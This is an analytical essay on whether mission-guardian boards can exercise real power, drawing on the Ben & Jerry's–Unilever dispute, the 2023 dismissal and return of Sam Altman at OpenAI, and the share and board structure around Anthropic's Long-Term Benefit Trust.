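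The outcome of a confrontation depends on how much each side would lose and how soon it could replace the other, and a board can improve its position in both respects before a dispute begins. Rajan and Zingales argue that Saatchi and Saatchi's directors acted far too late. To gain more control over the chairman, they should have taken an interest years earlier in who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, so that executives and clients depended on the firm as well as on him. Like most boards, they had left those matters to management.

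## The case that using such powers defeats their purpose

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, accept that a board with a public mission can have real power, but argue that using it can harm both the investors and the mission. They question an assumption shared by most defenders and sceptics of board power, that such a board would do some good if it got its way. Their main evidence is a long dispute involving an ice cream company.

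### Agents without principals

A *mission guardian*, in their terms, is a self-appointed person whom a company empowers to put its mission above its investors' wishes. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors qualify because they choose their own successors.

In economists' terms, ordinary directors are agents and the shareholders are their principal. Guardians act for society or humanity, which cannot replace or pay them. Nobody could sensibly tie their bonuses to how much they benefit humanity, because that benefit can't be measured the way accountants measure profit. Fried and Reiter therefore call guardians "agents without principals".

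The standard critique is that guardians give in to commercial pressure and so do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but point out that guardians can also do too much, because they have no principal to restrain them if they are reckless or mistaken.

If guardians sacrifice profit and the mission gains, the arrangement has worked as intended, so costing investors money doesn't by itself count as doing too much. The arrangement fails when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter judge this by the guardians' own idea of the mission, so they can call a decision self-defeating without saying whether its aim was good.

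An AI developer's board could easily defeat its own purpose by using its powers. If it abandons a lucrative but dangerous project, its engineers may take the work to another company, or a competitor without guardians may pick it up. For this reason, Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do society much good. In their view, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman endangered investors and may also have left the company less safe.

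### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever agreed to an unusual board to win the deal, and bought the company in 2000.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only by one another. Van den Hoek (2025) reports in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note in a New York University law journal, that the agreement obliged Unilever's holding company, the sole shareholder, to elect whomever the independent directors named.

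Unilever took charge of finance, operations and anything the agreement didn't expressly give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting the directors, and controlled the staff through the chief executive. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity, and it decided where the company's charitable donations went. The agreement offered little guidance on decisions that involved both conscience and business.

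The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would go against the social mission, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan.

The break came over Israel. A licensee there, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The board decided selling it in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so Zinger could not legally stop deliveries there. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

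The directors could not even control the wording of the announcement. The chief executive had a sentence added against their wishes, saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The people who ran the website answered to the chief executive, so the directors sent their own statement to NBC.

At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him everything he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. This made him an owner rather than a licensee, so he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent, or anyone else's, to renew his rights.

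The board sued Unilever the next month. A federal court refused an injunction because it found the threatened harm too speculative, but the board won a settlement in December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. That promise led the board to sue again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing statements about Israel. An arbitrator had already found that one of Unilever's refusals to consent was reasonable.

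In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum promptly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to include a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees. The former directors asked to add these changes to their lawsuit. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, reports that in August 2026 a judge dismissed most of the suit but let claims about payments and governance continue.

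### Which rights held

| Right under the 2000 agreement | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Independent directors choose their successors | It held for 25 years, until Magnum changed the bylaws |
| The board can block uses of the trademark | Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights instead |
| The board has primary responsibility for the social mission | The chief executive changed the 2021 announcement, and the board says Unilever later suppressed its statements |
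| Unilever must consult directors about the chief executive | The board says Unilever replaced the chief executive in 2025 without doing so |
| Unilever runs finance and operations | It held throughout |

Fried and Reiter think the directors had too much freedom, but van den Hoek draws a lesson about which legal protections last. The note ranks ways of protecting a company's mission. Keeping the shares in a few hands and restricting their sale ranks first, followed by giving a trusted group control of board seats, with vetoes, mission statements and contractual promises last. Because the independent directors picked one another, people committed to the mission stayed on the board and could keep suing a parent that owned every share. Their veto was much less effective because they had no practical way to enforce it.

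Van den Hoek expected control of the seats to survive the spin-off, but Magnum emptied them within a year of the note's publication. This seriously weakens the case for the ranking, though the former directors dispute that the bylaw changes were lawful. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose new directors. That would restore the form of the old arrangement, but the owner would have picked the first member.

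In The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026), Cohen complains that the new owner won't let the company criticise Donald Trump. Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice". If Cohen is right, the board seats protected something that the written promises alone could not.

### How much harm the directors did

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, a loss of almost $10 billion in market value. But Unilever also published disappointing results that month, as commodity prices rose. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Losses over a longer period are harder to attribute to the Ben & Jerry's dispute. By the same account, the states' pension funds sold holdings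 worth almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion.

Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. By then he had also faced an activist investor, criticism of the company's performance and a failed bid for a consumer health business, which a Reuters headline called the "GSK debacle". The directors certainly brought Unilever lawsuits, bad publicity and years of distraction, but no one knows how many billions they cost it.

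The damage to the mission is also less clear than it looks. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would probably have gone on selling ice cream under his licence, so the decision didn't create the sales it was meant to end. The directors lost the chance to end them later, but they got a little of what they wanted, since Zinger did not receive the English trademarks.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had strayed from the mission. They say it had to be nonpartisan and covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. But some of the text supported the directors. The company's articles also committed it to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and van den Hoek quotes a further passage supporting "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice".

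Their plan failed largely because Unilever ran the business and could dispose of its assets. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If they misjudged their power, the case illustrates the problem of a board with too little power as much as one with too much. A board with full control could have ended the sales, probably at even greater cost to Unilever. Stronger guardians might therefore have served their mission better while doing more harm to investors, so the result would not have been double trouble.

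Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but does not say for which side. This is a reason for some caution where the paper sides with Unilever, as it does on the scope of the mission. Van den Hoek's account is also somewhat slanted, because it relies heavily on Ben & Jerry's complaint to describe the break-up.

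### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Other mission-driven bodies control large listed companies without this sort of trouble. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

Fried and Reiter set aside Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controllers' missions depend on profit. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, so they want roughly what other shareholders want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to give the company a stable base, which it does by controlling the board, and it needs the company's cash to fund medical research and humanitarian work. Neither body has much reason to turn down a profitable product, whereas a foundation charged with making AI benefit humanity may have to.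 Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have controllers with a mission, but no outside investors to override.

These exclusions are reasonable, since the argument is about conflicts between mission and profit. But they leave only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three had a public crisis and the third is young, which is far too little evidence to estimate how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's directors also worked with Unilever for two decades before the crisis, and may have saved a factory.

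Fried and Reiter allow that a guardian arrangement might work indefinitely, and say they don't know whether OpenAI's is good for society. They worry about the guardians' successors, because nobody can guess who will sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board in twenty years. In 2000, nobody could have guessed that future directors of Ben & Jerry's would fight Unilever over the West Bank.

### Letting investors remove the guardians

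Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this power a failsafe. Fried and Reiter, who call it a kill switch, expect it to work mainly as a threat that leads the Trust's directors to avoid anything that would provoke investors into using it. Fried told Gioino that guardians can still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

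Letting investors interfere with the guardians takes away some of the guardians' ability to protect the public and makes them more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter think investors would probably leave the guardians alone if humanity were at risk, because few investors would oppose them in that case, and those who did might fear public anger or government intervention.

This reassurance works best for disasters that would also harm the investors. Suppose the directors want to delay a model. The delay would cost investors $20 billion and spare other people $50 billion of damage from cyberattacks. Investors who would bear little of that damage have a financial reason to remove the guardians, and they would have the same reason if the delay prevented no damage. An investor termination power therefore protects investors against guardians whose decisions cost them money, but it does much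 less to distinguish guardians who serve the mission from those who undermine it.

The Ben & Jerry's case is also weak evidence about guardians with full legal control, because its directors never had such control. OpenAI's directors had it in November 2023, when they controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive.

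## Could OpenAI's board make its decision stick in November 2023?

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman had the legal right to do so, and nobody had the right to overrule them, but within days they agreed to take him back. The fullest evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard evidence from them in spring 2026. Most of these witnesses had their own conduct to defend, and their accounts conflict in places.

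### Four votes out of six

In 2023 the board of a charity, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the commercial company behind ChatGPT. Investing in the commercial company gave investors no vote on the charity's directors. The law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, explained to the jury that a nonprofit has no owners who could vote its directors out. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer also thought it proper for a nonprofit's board to dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

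Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It was entitled to 49% of OpenAI's profits, up to a cap, according to a court filing by Musk's lawyers cited in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). Some news reports, such as Michigan Public's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023), wrongly described this as owning 49% of the company. Microsoft also had a contractual right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its sale of the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

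The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. These three held no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when it announced the dismissal.

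Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on 16 November ending Altman's employment. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a fellow director in writing, without a meeting or warning, so the four could also remove Altman and Brockman from the board. If one of the four had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three.

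Their majority was also recent. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Doing so required a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which didn't exist until several other directors had left. The remaining directors then couldn't agree on whom to add. Toner testified that Altman stalled on appointing another AI safety expert and mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups instead.

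### How the directors prepared

At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo making the case against Altman. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

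Toner told the jury that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and several of the incidents she listed involved what he had told them, or failed to tell them, about safety reviews. A board that depends on its chief executive for information has few remedies once it stops believing that person, and dismissal is the obvious one. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

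The directors investigated little of this themselves. Sutskever's memo suggested employees for them to talk to, but he had not spoken to several of the people it named and didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He had believed what Murati told him, and later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also misjudged the staff, as he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way".

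### From the dismissal to the agreement

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November and named Murati interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay on as president without his board seat, but he resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

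The remaining executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more bluntly than that. Whether or not she was right, her answer gave the executives no reason to stay. A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and closing the business could in some cases serve that purpose. Sutskever could imagine such cases but thought this was definitely not one of them.

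By the weekend both sides were looking for another organisation to rely on. Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. A merger could have given the board access to managers and researchers who did not depend on Altman.

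Sutskever recalled that the merger talks with Anthropic took place on the Saturday or Sunday, but he did not know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reports that Sutskever told the jury this merger "would kill a dream", but Courthouse News reports that he said this about an earlier idea of combining OpenAI with Tesla.

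On Sunday 19 November Murati, as interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Toner blamed Murati for failing to back a decision that her own complaints had helped bring about, and for not telling her team about those complaints. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that her own choice would shape the outcome.

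Murati remembers it differently. She agreed under questioning that Altman had undermined her, but said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). But in one of 78 texts that she and Altman exchanged between Sunday and Monday, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. The board had evidently given her its reasons, though she may have found them inadequate or heard them too late.

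The directors publicly called their decision the only way to defend OpenAI's mission, but they seem to have wavered in private. Altman asked Murati why, if they were so convinced, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. The same day, hundreds of employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. They objected to how the directors had carried out the dismissal and to their decision to replace Murati. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal announced three days earlier. He told the jury that he had feared OpenAI's destruction and that his reversal was a "Hail Mary" to save the company.

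### How many people signed

News reports differ on how many employees signed the letter, partly because more people kept signing and partly because reporters used different staff totals. A social media post reproduced by Search Engine Journal (2023) put the count on the Monday at 701 of 778 employees. Later that day, Michigan Public estimated the share at 97%, which matches the widely reported figure of 745 out of 770. Field reports more than 750 signatures "within days".

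| Time of count | Signatures | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| During Monday 20 November | 701 | 778 | 90% |
| Later on Monday | 745 | about 770 | 97% |
| Within days | more than 750 | 770 to 778 | at least 96% |

*Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) also gives a staff of roughly 770. The figure of 800 that Good Morning America used in March 2024 is probably rounded. By the end of Monday, about 745 of some 770 employees had signed. If all the signatories had carried out their threat, OpenAI would have had around 25 people left.

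### The settlement

Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, gave the directors little help. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

On Tuesday 21 November Altman texted Microsoft executives to ask what they thought of possible new directors. Musk's lawyers presented these messages as evidence of how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

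Late that day, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the board. The other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave.

Altman and Taylor confirmed these terms on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Murati returned to her old job. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

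### What each group could withhold

The executives were the first to have a decisive effect. The directors needed someone to run the company and persuade the staff that the dismissal was legitimate, and they had announced their "utmost confidence" in Murati. When she refused that role, they had to find an outsider over a weekend, and that person soon wanted proof from them.

On Friday only a few people had resigned, and a determined board might have managed without them. The staff gained power over the board on Monday, when nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave. Each employee could then expect to leave with colleagues, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

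Microsoft could also let them continue much the same work, because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, said the 2023 agreement covered everything OpenAI had developed or would develop during its term, except *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had "agency" and would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded.

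Microsoft also controlled the cloud capacity that OpenAI's models ran on, and Altman had once said that losing it would paralyse the company. Press accounts of Nadella's testimony mention no threat to cut OpenAI off, and he said he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. During the crisis, the capacity probably mattered more as something Microsoft could offer the people who left than as a threat. It is unclear how fast Microsoft could have given them enough capacity while meeting its obligations to OpenAI.

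Altman's dismissal put Thrive Capital's pending purchase of employees' shares in doubt, though the purchase went ahead in early 2024. Employees therefore stood to gain if Altman returned and the company recovered, but would lose a great deal if they actually left. Microsoft's executives discussed this problem with Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

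The lower figure was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over five years. Microsoft therefore had good reason to prefer Altman's return to hiring everyone. Nadella seems to have made the hiring offer partly as a precaution, since he said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Murati also worried about losing researchers to rivals, and on Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support to help prevent that.

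Sutskever's shares were apparently worth about $4 billion, more than anyone else's, but he testified that he had not worried about losing them.

The directors also had leverage, because only they could reinstate Altman or accept their own resignations. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority of the four remaining directors. They could have stayed in office indefinitely, in charge of the charity, its contracts and its model weights, with perhaps 25 employees. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but if she was right, they had changed their minds by Tuesday night.

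### The outside review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors had led to the dismissal, and that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because the law left the decision to the directors, who could reasonably have decided otherwise.

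The firm was more critical of how the directors carried out the dismissal. It found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders, and without giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Under oath, Sutskever called the process rushed, blamed the directors' inexperience, and told the jury that they had received poor legal advice.

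WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. McCauley's testimony may be consistent with this finding, even though several of the incidents she listed concerned safety reviews, because a director can object to being misled about a review without believing that the product was dangerous.

The review warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that ended the crisis. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had previously proposed him for the board. She also recalled that Taylor may have raised concerns about his own many connections to Altman. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. The review also did not simply vindicate Altman. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor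 telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith".

### Three readings of the reversal

The board had the power to remove Altman, but it could not make people work for the chief executive it had chosen. The company treated Altman as removed, and the directors replaced his first successor when she tried to bring him back. Those who think the board never had real power mainly cite the speed of the reversal. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, wrote that Nadella had forced the directors' hand with a job guarantee, and described OpenAI as under Microsoft's "de-facto control". This goes too far, because Altman, Microsoft and nearly the whole staff still needed the directors' agreement to reverse the decision.

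The crisis also provides little evidence about whether the directors could have controlled a model. They were trying to replace the chief executive, and no published account of the testimony describes them ordering a release, a shutdown or a change in training that week. If they had won, they would still have had to get a new chief executive and a resentful staff to run the models differently.

On another reading, the board had real power and lost it through poor preparation and silence about its reasons. Much of the evidence fits this reading. Nadella said he never got a specific answer when he asked why Altman had been dismissed, though he agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds to dismiss a chief executive. He called the affair "amateur city". Shear wanted evidence, and the staff complained about the process. The directors could have secured a committed successor first, told Microsoft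 shortly before the announcement, given employees a few concrete examples of what Altman had done, and tried to reassure them about the share sale.

But two of the people who knew most about the case against Altman still ended up on his side. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied its evidence. This suggests that explaining the reasons might not have been enough. However, both were reacting to what they expected everyone else to do. Sutskever said he thought the company would be destroyed, but did not say that he trusted Altman again. An explanation to the whole staff on Friday might have changed those expectations, especially if Murati had delivered it.

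The directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would block them if he found out, and with a majority of four to two they needed all four votes. The secrecy made the aftermath harder to manage, but warning Microsoft or consulting more executives would have made a leak more likely.

A third reading is that the board kept some of its power and used it to bargain. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although the staff had demanded that all the directors resign. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella signalled on 20 November that Microsoft would play a larger part in governance. However, Microsoft received a non-voting observer.

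Most of these gains were modest or short-lived. Altman was back on the board by March 2024, along with three new directors. It was the new directors who adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. If the old board wanted a chief executive it could trust, or directors who would watch Altman closely, it mostly failed.

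The second reading, that the board prepared poorly, explains the most. It accounts well for how quickly the board lost. It is much less certain that good preparation would have prevented the defeat, since Microsoft would still have had the same licence, cloud infrastructure and reasons to hire Altman.

Evidence about why employees signed would help distinguish between the first two readings. If those who had heard the directors' reasons signed as quickly as those who hadn't, the directors' silence was probably not the main cause. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent hires who had none would also help. Microsoft's internal papers would show whether it was ready to spend $25 billion or more and could supply the computing power immediately. If not, the directors gave in to a threat that Microsoft could not have carried out in full, and a better-informed board might have held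 on longer. A similar dismissal at another AI developer, with a successor ready and the reasons stated openly, would be even more informative.

Comparing successive drafts of the settlement would best test the third reading. If Altman's side offered an investigation and a board seat for D'Angelo from the start, the directors gained little by holding out. If it conceded those points only late on Tuesday, after almost all the staff had threatened to leave, the directors' votes still gave them some bargaining power.

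## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's trustees elect directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, a power OpenAI's four directors had. Anthropic's directors would have to do it, and how easily that could happen depends on the Trust's rules, who fills the other board seats, and what the founders do with the votes they gained in the listing.

### From one seat to a majority

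Anthropic created Class T, the Trust's special stock, when it closed a funding round in 2023. Its announcement that year, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees who would elect a majority of the board within four years. At first they could elect one of five directors. Under the charter, the last step to a majority would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The funding condition was met first, and by Time's dates the Trust was due its majority in November 2024.

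The trustees were slow to use their right to appoint directors. In 2024 the board had only four members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and his sister; Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected; and Jay Kreps, the only member the Trust had chosen. The trustees later added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, also joined. Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that the Trust did, since nobody else had a seat left to fill.

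Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the Trust four of the board's seven directors, apparently its first majority. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in October. If Time's dates were right, by October the Trust had held a majority for only a little over five weeks of the almost two years in which it had been entitled to one.

Trustees who expected a fight with management would probably have filled the open seat sooner. They may have expected none, or preferred to wait until the company had settled its new structure. Either way, their record is weak evidence of how the Trust would behave in a dispute, because for nearly all of its existence the directors it had appointed could not have outvoted the others.

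The trustees have mostly chosen people who have run or helped to run large companies, and none of the four is an AI safety researcher. Narasimhan has at least spent a career in an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator has seen the test results, experience that Anthropic emphasized when it announced the appointment. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the Trust seems to have appointed both of the directors who see a model's dangers most closely.

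### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus filed on 17 November 2026, gives almost the same summary of the share classes as October's version. The only substantive change is that Anthropic would create the employees' stock just before the offering closed rather than on its completion.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits | What changes or ends it |
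|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes | It does not convert into anything else |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes | It generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No | It has no expiry date |
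| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No | It ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Holders lose it if they join a rival |

The rule about rivals comes from one of the 33 contracts and other documents attached to the October filing and reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contains most of the other details on when a class ends.

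*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's majority of the board should not be added together or subtracted from each other. They are votes on different things. For example, either group can stop a sale of the company, but the Trust's directors would do so by voting together on the board, and the founders by voting their share.

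The founders' company has seven members, and most of them must agree before it can cast the Class F vote as a block. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan. An unnamed source put Dario Amodei's economic stake at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

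The filing confirmed the voting plan and allows a rough check of the founders' stake. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its public benefit fund are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. Each founder would then own about 1.4%, and all seven about 10%. Four founders who together own less than 6% of the company can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, which would not change the Class F vote.

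Founder control of this kind has become common. Lichtenberg cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders' voting majority does not give them control of most board seats.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A and so does not affect the result of that decision. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders always produce a majority unless someone abstains. Deadlock becomes more likely as founders leave, because six or four founders can split evenly.

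### Who elects the seven directors

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who held them in October 2026 | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Class A and Class F together, with the founders in the majority |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | Class A and Class F together, with the founders in the majority |
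| 4 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust, with an employee vote in some cases |

Investors lost the only board seat they could fill when the company listed its shares. Before the listing, Razavi could vote against the founders and still expect the investors' support at the next election. Whoever holds that seat now needs the founders' votes. According to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, buyers of Class A stock generally won't affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

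The Trust's choices are not entirely free either. The board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can send some of them to a vote of the employees who hold Class E stock.

Suppose the trustees fill the empty seat with a well-known critic of Anthropic's release schedule. If the rule covers that appointment, the committee could refer it to the staff, who would vote on whether to accept someone likely to delay their work and perhaps lower the value of their shares. If they refused, the trustees would presumably have to find another candidate. The Trust would still fill the seat, but it might have to choose someone more acceptable to the staff, whom its directors are supposed to supervise.

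This seems to be part of what Mowshowitz means when he warns that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders need the employees' agreement, which an independent-minded staff might withhold. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in 2023, and they had to threaten to resign to get their way. Anthropic's employees can lawfully resist a director they dislike without risking their jobs.

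The vote could also protect the mission if future trustees picked directors who wanted to weaken the company's safeguards. Researchers who had joined Anthropic because of those safeguards could then use their votes to resist. Anyone who joins a rival loses the stock, so at least the voters would not be working for a competitor.

### Could the Trust's directors dismiss the chief executive?

Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors, but they would have to rely on a board majority to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive.

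Under Delaware's default rules, the quorum stays at four even if a seat is empty. The results below assume that the three directors outside the Trust's group oppose the dismissal, except where noted in the table.

| Trust seats filled | Who attends and how they vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All four Trust directors for, three others against | Dismissed, 4 to 3 |
| 4 | Three Trust directors for, one against with the three others | Stays, 3 to 4 |
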